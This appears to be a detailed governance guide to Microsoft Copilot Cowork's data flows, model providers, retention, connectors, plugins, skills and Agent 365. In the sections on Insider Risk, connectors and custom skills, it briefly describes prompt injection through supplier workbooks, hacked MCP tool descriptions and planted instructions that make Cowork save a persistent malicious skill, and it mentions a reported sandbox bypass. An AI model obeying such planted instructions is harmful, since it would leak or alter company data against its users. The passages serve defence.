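This should be enough to reconstruct most of the finance task. The transcript would have the employee's request, OneDrive would have the merged workbook, and a search of the mailbox should find the email. The list doesn't include the half-merged tables from the temporary environment or the programs that Cowork wrote to merge the workbooks. The programs could be important if the dispute is about how a wrong number got into the accounts. Microsoft also doesn't mention the Aether containers that Topedia Blog's administrator found.

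The source files may change before anyone looks at them. If someone corrects the Confidential workbook in October, an investigator in December will want to know what it contained in September. Copilot can preserve the exact version of a file that a response linked to, even if someone later edits or deletes the original. This works only if the company has set up a retention label for Purview to apply automatically, and Microsoft's description of the feature covers Copilot but doesn't mention Cowork.

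### How long the records last

Companies use retention policies to control how long they keep conversations. A policy can preserve a copy of conversations that a user deletes, which lawyers tend to want, or delete all conversations after a set period, such as a year, which privacy officers tend to want. Microsoft scheduled Cowork's retention controls for 22 June, six days after it started selling the product widely.

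Some companies may have lost this protection without noticing. Microsoft originally stored Copilot's records in the same hidden mailbox folder as Teams messages, and retention policies for Teams chats covered both. Redmond (2026) explains in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* that Microsoft planned to remove Copilot from those policies in late October. A company that still relied on a Teams policy now needs a separate one for Copilot.

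If an organization doesn't create a retention policy, no error message will appear, but when an employee deletes a conversation, there may be no preserved copy if lawyers later need it. Redmond writes about Copilot and not specifically about Cowork, but Cowork's prompts and responses are also in the user's mailbox. An administrator should check that a policy exists before a legal dispute begins, because a new policy can't recover a conversation that has already been deleted.

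It's also unclear which Cowork records these policies cover. In June, Microsoft's Purview page for Cowork had no section on retention. A policy for prompts and responses may not affect the task logs and screenshots that Microsoft keeps "for limited periods", since those are Microsoft's own operational records.

### Rules that watch for misuse

Purview can also search for possible misconduct without a legal request. Insider Risk Management looks for patterns that suggest an employee is stealing data or breaking security rules. It is meant for cases like the departing employee who asks Cowork to gather every pricing document. Communication Compliance checks prompts and responses for problems such as threats, harassment and the sharing of sensitive information. Both tools hide people's names by default, so an analyst can review an alert before learning who it is about.

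For AI, Microsoft recommends an Insider Risk template called Risky AI usage, which covers access to protected material and prompt injection attacks. Its findings also go to Microsoft Defender, where a security team can compare them with other signs of an attack. Analysts should be careful with prompt injection alerts because Insider Risk is meant to catch employees who do something wrong. If the attack came from a supplier's workbook, the employee whose account triggered the alert is the victim.

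Microsoft describes both tools as ways to detect and investigate problems, so they don't replace the approval dialog or a DLP rule. An email takes seconds to arrive, and an alert may come too late to stop it. The tools are more useful against slow misuse, such as an employee who copies 20 files a day for a month, because an early alert gives the company time to act before the employee copies the rest.

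An administrator could also miss Cowork's activity by looking in the wrong part of Purview's Data Security Posture Management, a set of reports on where sensitive data is and how people use it with AI. The activity appears in the AI activities tab of the activity explorer, but in June Microsoft said that it didn't appear in the Apps and agents dashboard or on the AI observability page. Those two sound like the obvious places to check on an AI agent, and someone who opened only them could wrongly conclude that nobody in the company used Cowork.

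## Which AI models receive the data and where they run

The AI model that plans Cowork's work can run in a different place from the sandbox that holds the files. Each time the model has to choose a step, Cowork sends text from the task to the model's servers, some of which Microsoft doesn't run. A company that knows where Cowork processes its files therefore still has to find out who runs the model that reads from them, and in which country.

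### What Cowork sends to the model

In the finance task, the model receives whatever the programs in the sandbox print, not the workbooks themselves. Cowork's software, which Microsoft runs, normally sends that output to the model's servers with standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of any loaded skills.

Models of this kind keep nothing between calls, so the software normally resends the conversation each time. If ten sample rows from the Confidential workbook are in the second input, they are probably also in the twentieth. The connection is normally encrypted, but a model can only work on readable text, so whoever runs its servers has to handle the rows unencrypted.

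How much text leaves the sandbox depends on the task. The merge may need only column names and a few sample rows, but checking a contract for unusual clauses requires sending the model the whole contract. The number of files Cowork opened is therefore a poor estimate of how much text a model received.

### The models in Cowork and who runs them

When Microsoft began selling Cowork in June, the standard version ran on Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was in preview. The list has changed often since then. On 1 July, futurework.blog's *Same prompt, different models* (2026) compared the results and costs of three models in Cowork, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5. rquickenden's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Adds New AI Models and Auto-Routing* (2026) reported the arrival of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in September. Office Watch's *GPT 6.1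 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) describes two more models that reached Copilot by early October and probably Cowork too.

The latest additions are GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), they began rolling out in Copilot, including Cowork, on 20 November. Microsoft may have withdrawn some of the older models. Employees see only the models their company allows.

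In its June release post, Microsoft also promised Cowork 1, its own fine-tuned model, which would handle everyday tasks at a much lower cost and arrive "in the coming weeks". More than three months later, rquickenden still listed Microsoft's own models as coming soon, and it's unclear whether Cowork 1 has been released since.

As of June, OpenAI's models ran in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Data for Claude went from Azure to Anthropic's servers, which were in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mainly in the United States. So if a German company had switched on Claude, its workbooks could have been in a European sandbox while sample rows from them went to an American data centre.

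The June list also included an image generator that Microsoft called Imagen 2, without saying who runs it. Imagen is Google's name for its image models, so a company that makes pictures with Cowork has reason to ask Microsoft who runs the generator.

Most employees probably don't choose a model, because the default setting, Auto, picks one to suit the task. Microsoft recommends Auto for most work. If both Claude and GPT models are switched on, the finance employee could ask for the same merge on two Fridays and have different companies' servers process the sample rows. A company that cares which provider processes its data therefore has to decide in the administrator settings.

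### Microsoft's terms for Anthropic

In data protection law, a processor handles data on behalf of the company that decides what the data is for, and a subprocessor is a supplier that the processor brings in to help. When a customer's text goes to Claude, Microsoft is normally the processor and Anthropic the subprocessor.

Microsoft says its subprocessors may use customer data only to provide the services it hired them for. Each one must pass a security and privacy assessment before it starts, and Microsoft checks on it afterwards. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and automatically notifies administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK of changes. It tells other customers to sign up for these notices.

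Anthropic took on this role in January 2026. Before that, a company that wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms. Now Microsoft's Product Terms, data protection addendum and enterprise data protection commitments apply to ordinary Claude models, according to Microsoft's page on Anthropic. If Anthropic mishandled the finance figures, the customer could pursue Microsoft under its existing contract. Under its copyright commitment, Microsoft also promises to defend customers against copyright claims over output from Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

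Microsoft says in Cowork's application card that it doesn't use prompts, responses or Microsoft Graph data to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Copilot. Lamanna (2026) repeated the commitment for customer data in November, in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*. Customers can't check this from outside, so they have to rely on the contract. The wording also leaves unclear what data Microsoft used to fine-tune Cowork 1.

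Retention is less clear. Microsoft sets apart a group of Claude models that require Anthropic to store customer data, which implies that Anthropic doesn't store data from the others. Because this is only implied, a bank or hospital should ask for written confirmation of whether data from the other models is stored and, if so, for how long.

### Claude models that keep customer data

The models in the separate group include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If a company turns them on, Anthropic handles the data as an independent processor under its own terms. Microsoft warns in its current documentation that the stored data is "not subject to your Microsoft Customer Agreement", as quoted in Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026).

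Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* sets out the retention periods from the July version of Microsoft's page:

- Anthropic stores most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days.
- If its safety classifiers flag a possible breach of its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years.
- It can keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

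Anthropic doesn't train models on this data without the customer's express permission. *Copilot*, an article by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, gives the same periods.

Microsoft was wary of these terms. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reported in June that the company had temporarily barred its staff from using Fable 5 because sensitive information could be exposed in Anthropic's systems. A customer with similarly sensitive information has good reason to be equally careful.

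These models are off by default everywhere, and it's unclear whether Cowork can use them. Microsoft's June guidance listed only Claude Opus and Sonnet for Cowork. Everywan still advises companies to check that nobody switched the models on "just to try" them, because ticking one box changes which company's terms apply to the data.

### The EU Data Boundary

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft introduced it in three phases, starting in January 2023, and announced its completion in February 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It is part of the contract, and eligible customers don't pay extra for it.

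The boundary isn't a law, and being covered by it doesn't by itself make a company compliant with the EU's data protection rules. Microsoft also allows some data to leave it. Everywan points out that customers who have bought Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several regions, aren't covered at all, even if their tenant is in the EU.

Claude was one of the exceptions to the EU Data Boundary throughout Cowork's first eight months. On 7 January, two months before announcing Cowork, Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its published list of continuing data transfers out of the boundary. It therefore kept Claude off by default in the EU and EFTA. When Cowork became generally available in June, the standard version ran only on Claude, so European companies had to either wait or accept the transfer of their data out of the boundary.

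Companies that want to keep their data in Europe can use GPT models instead of Claude, but this may not be enough. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* describes a setting, introduced by Microsoft on 17 April, that lets Copilot's models process data outside the EU when demand is high. It was on by default for many EU and EFTA tenants, although it may have been off for large businesses, schools and the public sector. Cowork follows Copilot's data residency model, so these companies should check the setting even if they never use Claude.

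Lamanna announced on 5 November that Claude processing for EU and EFTA customers, including in Cowork, would move inside the boundary by the end of 2026. Customers who already use Claude don't have to do anything. In the same post, he said Claude was off by default in these countries. Less than ten days later, Topedia Blog reported that Microsoft would turn Claude on by default on 9 December for tenants that had never chosen a setting.

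Microsoft plans to start moving the processing in early December, but Lamanna's deadline is the end of the year. If the move isn't complete by 9 December, a company that does nothing could have Claude switched on while its data still goes to the United States. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) says the announcement removes "an important compliance concern", but that will be true only once the move is finished. Until Microsoft confirms this, a company with strict rules should choose "No users".

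The move also addresses only where Claude runs. Lamanna doesn't say whose data centres Microsoft will use in Europe, or whether Anthropic will still operate the servers. A company that worries about a second supplier handling its data, or about American firms in general, would gain little from the move.

### Britain, Australia and government customers

| Location of the tenant | Claude until 9 December | Claude from 9 December, if nobody has made a choice | Where Claude processes the data |
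|---|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | Off | On | Moving into the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Off | On | Reportedly the United States |
| Most other countries | On since January | On | Mainly the United States, as of June |
| US government and sovereign clouds | Unavailable | No change announced | Not applicable |

Microsoft is also turning Claude on by default for British companies, but Anthropic processes their data in the United States, according to a report in The Register cited by Constantin (2026) in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, published on 2 December, adds that Microsoft hasn't announced any commitment to process the data in the UK. Microsoft can at least argue that it is switching Claude on in the EU because the data will stay in the region, but it can't make that argument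 in Britain.

Australian companies have had a similar problem since the launch. In late 2025, Microsoft began offering to process Copilot data within Australia, but it excluded Anthropic's models from that commitment. In IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*, Australian governance specialist John Hoy says that "the moment a request routes to Claude, that guarantee falls away." Claude was on by default there, so a company that had chosen local processing could easily have missed the exception.

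Government customers have had no access to Claude in Copilot, and administrators in government clouds don't see a setting for it. Early in the year, Microsoft explained that the models lacked FedRAMP certification, the US government's security approval for cloud services. This would have ruled out the June version of Cowork, which depended on Claude. Using the GPT models could remove this obstacle, but Microsoft may still not offer Cowork to government customers.

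### Whether the data stays inside Microsoft 365

Microsoft writes in Cowork's application card, "Your organizational data remains within Microsoft 365", just after naming Anthropic as the supplier of Cowork's models. Microsoft made an even stronger claim on its August product page, that the data stays in the customer's tenant.

Both statements are defensible if "data" means only stored files and mailboxes. But most people would also count the rows a model reads, and according to Directions on Microsoft, those rows left Microsoft's cloud whenever Cowork used Claude. By that broader definition, the claim was false for the models that the standard version of Cowork used in June.

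Microsoft is more careful in its June guidance for administrators, where it promises that "no data leaves Microsoft" only for models it hosts and operates itself. An administrator could reasonably conclude that data leaves Microsoft when Cowork uses other models.

Microsoft's reply is mainly about the contract. Lamanna stresses that enterprise data protection covers Claude, that customer data doesn't train foundation models, and that administrators decide who can use Claude. He also writes that European customers "will no longer need to choose" between Claude and Microsoft's regional commitments, effectively admitting that they had to choose before.

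This is a good enough answer for many companies. They already rely on suppliers who have their own suppliers, and having Anthropic bound by Microsoft's contract is better than negotiating a second one. It would not help a bank that had told its regulator, based on the application card, that customer records never leave Microsoft's systems.

### How administrators can limit the models

The main control is the "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors" page, under Copilot > Settings in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. An AI Administrator or Global Administrator can allow Anthropic for all users, no users, or specific users and groups. Microsoft scheduled the group option for late April, and before that the choice applied to the whole tenant. The same choices now exist for OpenAI, according to Topedia Blog. Administrators can also turn off individual models, for instance to keep one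 version of Claude and block another.

Berry (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, notes that a change can take several hours to apply. A change therefore won't stop a task already sending text to the wrong provider.

An administrator could turn Claude off for the finance team and leave it on for the rest of the company. Cowork would then have to use another provider's model for the merge. But the setting applies by person, so an administrator can't use it to send General workbooks to Claude and Confidential ones to GPT. To keep Confidential files away from Claude for everyone, the company has to switch Claude off or use a data loss prevention rule, which would also keep those files away from Cowork's other models.

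Switching Anthropic off may also disable more than Claude. Microsoft warns that some features work only with Anthropic's models, and in March it made Anthropic a requirement for Cowork itself. The addition of GPT models suggests Cowork could now run without Claude, but it would be safer to test this with a small group before changing the setting for everyone.

On 9 December, Microsoft is retiring the option that allowed Claude only in apps such as Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and moving tenants that use it to "All users". Unless an administrator picks a narrower setting first, the change will allow Claude in the rest of Copilot too, including in Cowork if the company has enabled it.

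## Browser use, plugins and connectors that reach outside Microsoft 365

If an employee connects Cowork to an outside service or lets it use a website, company data can go to that service or site whichever model is doing the planning, so switching off a model provider doesn't stop Cowork from sending data to other firms.

Cowork can reach services outside Microsoft 365 in two ways. It can operate a website as a person would, by clicking and typing, which is called browser use, or it can exchange data directly with the service's software through a connector. Skills are only instructions, but they can include steps that use either method. A plugin is an installable package that contains skills, connectors or both.

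| | What goes in | Where it runs | Whose sign-in it uses | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | Whatever Cowork types or clicks on a site | Edge, on the employee's computer | The employee's open sessions | A tenant switch and the company's rules for Edge |
| Connector | The details of each tool call | The publisher's server | Usually the employee's account with the service | Administrators can block it, and the employee approves changes |
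| Plugin skill | The conversation and attached files | Cowork, in the cloud | The employee's Microsoft 365 account | Administrators can block the plugin |
| Custom skill | The conversation and attached files | Cowork, in the cloud | The employee's Microsoft 365 account | Mostly the employee's own judgment |

### A hidden tab on the employee's computer

In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks Cowork to file an expense claim in Concur, a travel and expenses service. Cowork works out that it needs the website and opens a hidden tab in Edge, Microsoft's browser, on the employee's computer. According to Microsoft's guide to browser use, the tab has the employee's existing sign-ins and cookies, the small files that let a website recognise someone who has already signed in. Cowork can therefore open the same pages the employee can.

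The first time this happens, Cowork shows a notice in the chat and waits for the employee to select "I understand". After that, it asks for approval before submitting personal data or changing something on a site. It brings the tab to the front only when it needs a person, for example to enter a security code or sign in again after a session expires.

Passwords, cookies and session data stay on the computer. This is a good design because anyone who steals a session cookie can often get into the account without the password. But Microsoft doesn't make the same promise about page contents. The model can't choose the next click without them, so text or pictures of the page must leave the computer. Microsoft also keeps screenshots for limited periods, according to its getting-started guide, which is further evidence that page contents leave the computer.

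Browser use also makes it harder to know what Cowork can reach. An administrator can look up an employee's SharePoint sites, but no Microsoft 365 report lists every website where that employee is still signed in. Those sites might include a bank, a supplier's ordering portal and a personal email account opened in the work browser.

### The tenant switch and the site rules

Browser use is off by default. An administrator turns it on with a checkbox in the Cowork settings of the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Employees must also use Cowork on the web and sign in to Edge with the same work account. Browser use doesn't work in the desktop or mobile apps, or in private windows.

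Once browser use is on, Cowork follows the rules that the company already applies to Edge. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, these include allowlists, blocklists and view-only policies for websites. Web filtering, sign-in rules and data loss prevention also apply. If a data loss prevention rule blocks a step, Cowork tells the employee which step was blocked and, if the policy allows, suggests how to do it manually.

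Reusing these rules saves work, but companies wrote most of them for people. For example, a company may want its staff, but not Cowork, to use the payroll website, and blocking the site in Edge would keep out both. A view-only policy might be a reasonable compromise, but Microsoft doesn't explain in the guidance whether a company can apply one to Cowork alone.

The audit log gets an entry for each browser task that Cowork starts. Microsoft doesn't say whether the entry includes the pages Cowork visited or what it typed. The website's own history may not help much either, because Cowork uses the employee's session, so its changes will look like the employee's.

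### A hands-on test in August

Vesa Nopanen's *Copilot Cowork browser use* (futurework.blog, 2026) describes two tests of the feature. In the first, Cowork built an agent from a full written specification in Agent Builder, Microsoft's web tool for making simple agents. It worked through the forms and set up the right data sources, using fewer than 1,000 credits, or less than $10 at Microsoft's pay-as-you-go price.

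For the second task, Cowork ran an agent in the browser, turned its output into a report and emailed it. The task cost 241 credits, or about $2.41. Combining these steps saves the employee from copying anything from the website into a document.

Some of Nopanen's attempts at the first task failed. In one, Cowork couldn't find the right data source, but a person could have taken over and finished the job. That failure was fairly harmless. Picking the wrong customer in a finance app and carrying on would be much worse.

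Both tests used Microsoft's own tools, so they provide little evidence of how well Cowork handles a supplier's fifteen-year-old portal. Nopanen expects old systems like that to be among the best uses for the feature, because many of them have no other way to connect.

Nopanen also found that browser use works only while the employee's browser session is active, so it cannot run scheduled or background tasks. If the computer goes to sleep, Cowork pauses the browser task until the employee returns to the conversation and asks it to continue.

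Browser use entered Frontier in June and was still in preview on 28 August. It's unclear whether it has left preview since. The subtitle of Microsoft's November update on Cowork mentions new plugins and three other improvements, but not browser use. Nopanen recommends turning browser use on in a test environment first, which still seems right.

### What is left of "only in a cloud environment"

When a company turns on browser use, Copilot Cowork still plans and processes files in the cloud, but it also acts through a program on the employee's computer, where sign-ins are stored. Spataro's March statement that Cowork works "only in a cloud environment" is therefore not true for that company, and neither is his other statement, "We actually don't work locally". Copilot Cowork has become more like Claude Cowork, which could work in the Chrome browser from the start.

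Microsoft was more careful in its June release post, saying that cloud hosting means "files are not stored locally", which could still be accurate. The same sentence adds that tasks keep running when the laptop is off, but that isn't true of browser steps.

A company that chose Cowork because it stays off employees' computers can leave browser use off and keep nearly everything else.

### Who publishes plugins and who lets them in

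Microsoft, its partners and its customers can publish plugins. In June, Microsoft's own plugins connected Cowork to its Dynamics 365 business apps and its Fabric data service. Partner plugins came from companies such as Moody's, Morningstar and monday.com.

Employees can get partners' plugins from the Microsoft 365 App Store once an administrator has made them available. Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork* describes how an administrator can install a plugin for everyone or for chosen groups, or block it completely. Employees can't remove a plugin that an administrator has installed for them, but they can switch it off. The plugins for Dynamics 365 Sales and Customer Service are on by default, so a company that wants to review them has to switch them off first.

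Before publishing a plugin in the store, Microsoft reviews the package, its skills and connectors, and its compliance with Microsoft's app security requirements. Packages that people upload directly do not go through this review, and Microsoft says in the June document that uploads are only for development and testing.

Heil found that by November, employees could upload a plugin and share it with specific colleagues without an administrator's approval. They needed approval only to publish it to the whole organisation. Cowork also accepts packages made for Claude and converts them automatically. Microsoft offers no single setting that turns sharing off. An administrator can block a plugin after finding it, but this doesn't stop conversations that are already using it.

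Controls on store plugins are therefore stronger than controls on uploaded ones. In June, Microsoft advised companies to control uploads with their existing policy on custom apps, but administrators should test whether that policy also covers uploads from Cowork's Customize page. The only alternative in the June document that blocks all uploads is to disable plugins for the whole tenant, which also removes the ones Microsoft has reviewed.

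### What a connector sends

Most of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI agent to call tools in another service. The publisher runs an MCP server on the internet. When Cowork needs the service, it requests a list of tools from the server, and the model selects one and fills in the details of the request. The server carries out the request and returns the result.

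Cowork fetches the list of tools each time, so a publisher can add or change a tool after Microsoft's review. The model also reads the publisher's descriptions of the tools, so a hacked server could use them for prompt injection.

Employees must sign in to each service themselves, as an administrator can't do it for them. According to Microsoft's guide for users, they sign in once per connector, and Cowork keeps the authorisation for all later conversations until the employee or an administrator revokes it. An employee who connected a credit database for one project in March may well have forgotten by December that Cowork still has access.

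itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft says that plugin access is based on the user's existing permissions. That works if employees sign in with their own accounts. But Cowork also supports servers that need no sign-in and servers that use an API key, a secret code that usually identifies an app or a company instead of a person. In either case, the outside service may be unable to identify the employee and apply that person's permissions. A company should ask the publisher which method a connector uses before approving it.

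Even a search sends data outside Microsoft 365. If an employee preparing a confidential takeover asks Cowork to look up the target in a credit database, the database's owner can see from the search terms that somebody at the company is interested in that firm. Cowork might not ask for approval first, because tools that only read data are set to "Always allow" by default.

### Connectors that can change data

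Besides the connectors in plugins, Microsoft offers federated connectors, which fetch data live from the outside service without copying it into Microsoft's search index. *Federated Copilot connectors* (Bhatia, 2026) announced their general availability on 5 May. At first they could only read data, and in June Microsoft was still telling publishers that it would enable only tools that search and fetch.

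Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) announced on 9 November that write actions were generally available in Copilot Chat and Cowork. Copilot can create, update and delete data in a connected app if the publisher provides the necessary tools. Microsoft's examples include creating tasks in Jira, a project tracker, and turning approved rows in an Excel workbook into records in an accounting system. The change was smaller for Cowork than it sounds, because Microsoft had already said in June that partner plugins could act on data as well as read it.

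By default, the employee approves each write action on a confirmation card that shows the tool, the connector and the details Cowork is about to send.

Administrators have controls in four places, which KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* (2026) lists from the broadest to the narrowest:

1. **Publisher type:** allow or block all connectors from Microsoft, from the company itself or from outside publishers, including future ones.
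2. **User access:** choose who can use any agent or plugin at all. The default is everyone.
3. **Individual connectors:** switch one on or off, or limit it to certain people or groups.
4. **Tools:** block a whole connector or a single tool.

Write tools come with the connector, so there is no separate switch for writing. KBY Technologies concludes that once a connector is on, the only limits are the confirmation card and the user's permissions in the other system. This slightly overstates the problem, because if blocking a single tool works as Microsoft describes, an administrator could keep a connector's search tool and block its delete tool.

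Administrators may have trouble finding a connector's delete tool. Microsoft is adding a list of tools to each connector's page, labeled read, write or delete, but it still marks the list as "Coming soon" in its documentation and says some connectors won't have it. The tools shown also depend on the permissions of the account the administrator uses to sign in to the outside service. An administrator with a basic account in a finance app, for example, might see no delete tool and wrongly assume that nobody has one.

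A company that hasn't checked these settings may already have some connectors turned on. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by longform.social, administrators get seven days to review a Microsoft-published federated connector before it becomes available to users. That is a short time if the legal department has to read another company's terms.

### Custom skills

Each custom skill in an employee's OneDrive has its own folder under Documents/Cowork/skills. The folder's SKILL.md file holds the skill's name, description and instructions. Companion files, such as a price list, can be up to 5 MB each and 10 MB in total.

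Cowork loads custom skills automatically and decides which ones to use. Microsoft's *Customize Copilot Cowork* advises people to describe when Cowork should use a skill, because the description helps it choose. A skill described as "use for all finance work" could therefore affect the four-workbook merge even if the employee never mentions the skill. The side panel shows which skills are active, but a skill's name is a useful warning only to an employee who knows what the skill contains.

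In Cowork's application card, Microsoft says that it doesn't validate custom skills, whether a user or the user's company wrote them. The company is therefore responsible for checking these instructions, including any that employees downloaded from strangers. Heil notes that employees can share skill files through OneDrive, so one bad skill can spread through a department quickly.

A malicious skill is also more dangerous than a malicious workbook in that Cowork is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, whereas an attacker has to trick the model into obeying a workbook. For example, PromptArmor reported a sandbox bypass that started with a malicious skill.

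A skill doesn't give Cowork new permissions, and sensitive actions should still need approval. The risk is greatest when the employee has chosen "Always allow" for a connector, because a skill could then use that connector to change records without an approval prompt.

Attackers could also try to make Cowork write the skill. Employees can create and edit skills by talking to Cowork, so a supplier's document might contain a planted instruction to save a new one. If that worked, the attack would continue in later conversations, after the document was gone. Cowork should ask before writing the file, and an employee who sees an unexpected request to save a skill should cancel it.

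Disabling plugins might not stop custom skills from loading. Microsoft says this stops plugin skills and connectors from loading, but it doesn't mention custom skills. A company that wants everyone to follow the same finance procedure could review one skill and distribute it in its own plugin. Employees would then have less reason to share copies, and administrators could block the plugin if they found a mistake.

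### Updating a record in an outside finance app

Suppose the finance employee asks Cowork to merge the four workbooks and write the summary as usual, but then to update the quarterly revenue record in a third-party finance app instead of emailing the auditor. The administrator has approved a connector for the app, and the employee has signed in to it.

After the merge, the model outputs a tool call to update the record. The call might contain the quarter, the total and a short note taken from the summary. Cowork shows these details on the confirmation card, and the employee chooses "Allow once". Cowork then sends the call to the connector's server, and the finance app checks that the employee may edit the record and updates the total.

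Microsoft's data commitments stop applying to that copy of the figures once the call reaches the other company's server. The finance app's terms then determine how long the company keeps the data, which country it stores it in, who can read it and whether the company can train AI models on it. Microsoft more or less says this in the notice that longform.social reposted, where it tells administrators to review their agreements with outside providers, including the data residency and licensing terms, before enabling connectors.

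Several of Microsoft's protections also stop applying once data leaves Microsoft 365. The Confidential label is attached to the workbook, so a number copied from it into another company's database won't have the label. Lawyers who search the employee's mailbox will find the conversation, but they will have to get the record's history from the finance app. If the employee later deletes the conversation, the record doesn't change.

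The company probably entered its revenue figures in the app by hand before it had Cowork, under a contract its lawyers had read. The new risk is mostly in the note, because a summary of four workbooks might include a sentence from the Confidential one that nobody would have typed into the app. An employee can reduce this risk by asking Cowork to update only the total, and should read the card as carefully as they would read an email they were about to send outside the company.

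Data also comes back into Microsoft 365. If Cowork reads last quarter's record to compare the totals, the result becomes part of the conversation stored there. The original record stays in the source system, as Microsoft said of federated connectors in April, but anything Cowork quotes in a response is also stored in Microsoft 365, under a second set of terms.

The company that runs a connector may not run the app it connects to. On Microsoft's June list, enosix offers access to orders and invoices in SAP, a business software system. A customer's contract with SAP may not mention enosix. Another plugin on the list, the note-taker TeamsMaestro, runs on ChatGPT and Claude. A company could switch Claude off in Copilot and still have Claude process its meeting notes through this plugin, presumably under TeamsMaestro's terms with Anthropic.

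If the finance app has no connector, Cowork could use the app's website. No connector publisher would then receive the figures, and the company's existing contract with the finance app would still apply. But Cowork would be using a browser that is also signed in to other sites, and the model would have to read whatever else was on the page. If the company trusts the publisher, a connector is probably safer, because an administrator can limit it to certain people and tools.

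The browser has one advantage if the employee schedules the update for 6 p.m. every Friday: browser use can't run unattended, so that step would have to wait for a person. With a connector set to "Always allow", Cowork could change the record every week with nobody watching. The finance team could prevent this in the app by giving the employee's account permission to draft changes but not to post them.

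## How Agent 365 finds agents and gives them identities

A company can set every control for Cowork correctly and still have another agent that an employee built, connected to the customer database and forgot about. Administrators can't check that agent's permissions or switch it off if they don't know it exists. Microsoft made Agent 365, its product for listing, monitoring and governing agents, generally available on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

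Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025, four months before Cowork. It cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that there would be 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Microsoft sponsored the forecast, so the number deserves some suspicion. Still, it is reasonable to worry about agents spreading quickly, because an employee can now build a simple one in minutes, often without asking anyone.

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, however many agents a company has. The licence covers each person who manages or sponsors agents, or who uses agents to do work on their behalf. In its product FAQ, Microsoft recommends a licence for everyone who interacts with an agent that Agent 365 manages. If all 5,000 employees of a company do so, the bill is $75,000 a month. Agent 365 also comes with Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 bundle that includes Copilot and the E5 licence. Kahn puts the price of the bundle's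 parts, bought separately, at $117.

### Where agents resemble staff and where they don't

Microsoft's premise is that companies should manage agents the way they manage people, with the systems they already have. Spataro told Kahn that the key insight behind Agent 365 was that Entra, Purview, Defender and Intune, which manages employees' devices, could also manage agents. As part of this argument, he said that agents are "as subject to phishing attacks as people are" and that an agent with an email address also gets spam and can respond to it.

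Agents are like employees up to a point. Both sign in, both need only some files, and a stranger's message can trick either. A security team that already knows how to disable a hijacked employee's account would rather use the same system for agents than learn a second one.

A company usually hires people one at a time, with a contract and a start date, so it has a fairly good list of them. Agents can appear without any of that, and an agent can keep running for years after its builder has left the company.

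The phishing comparison probably makes agents look safer than they are. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 employees, a few may fall for it, and someone may report it to the IT department. If 100 agents share a model and a set of instructions, an email that fools one may fool most of them. A company also can't discipline an agent for a leak, so a person has to be responsible for it.

The existing systems also don't cover agents automatically. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that a sign-in policy aimed at users doesn't apply to the user accounts that some agents have. An administrator who treats agents as ordinary staff could leave those accounts without a policy.

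### How agents get into the registry

The registry is a list of the company's agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Entra used to have its own, but Microsoft began retiring it on 1 May so that Agent 365 would be the "single source of truth", according to Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026). Agents get into the registry in several ways:

| Kind of agent | How it gets into the registry | What the company has to do |
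|---|---|---|
| Made by Microsoft | Automatically | Nothing |
| Built by the company with Microsoft's tools | Automatically, in some cases only after publication | Approve it before it goes to the whole organisation |
| Made by a partner | The partner builds in support for Agent 365 | Decide who can use it |
| Built by the company with other tools | Developers connect it to Agent 365 | The development work |
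| Running on Amazon's, Google's or another supported platform | Agent 365 copies the details from the platform | Connect the platform |
| Running on an employee's computer | Defender detects it | Enrol the computer in Defender |

Suppose the sales manager built the forgotten agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little programming, and submitted it for the whole company to use. According to a Microsoft guide from the preview period, the agent then appears in a Requests tab, where an administrator can read its description and see its data sources and tools. To publish it, the administrator chooses who can install it, applies a template of security policies, and consents to the permissions it needs. If the manager changes the agent later, colleagues keep the old version until an administrator approves the new one.

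People can use an agent that hasn't gone through that process. The registry has a separate category for agents that their creators have shared themselves, and many employees may already rely on one of these by the time an administrator first sees it.

Drafts are harder to find. In its guide to agent management, Microsoft says administrators can see drafts from Copilot Studio, but not from Agent Builder, SharePoint or Foundry, its platform for professional developers. A draft can still do harm, because its builder may be testing it on real customer data.

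Administrators may get different agent totals depending on where they look. Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) explains that the Microsoft 365 admin centre counts agents published to channels, while the Power Platform admin centre counts every agent built there, including drafts. SharePoint agents are files in document libraries, and finding them means searching every site. Orchestry has a commercial interest in this problem, but Microsoft also warns that its registry and usage reports can differ slightly because they update at different times.

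### What an entry shows and who owns the agent

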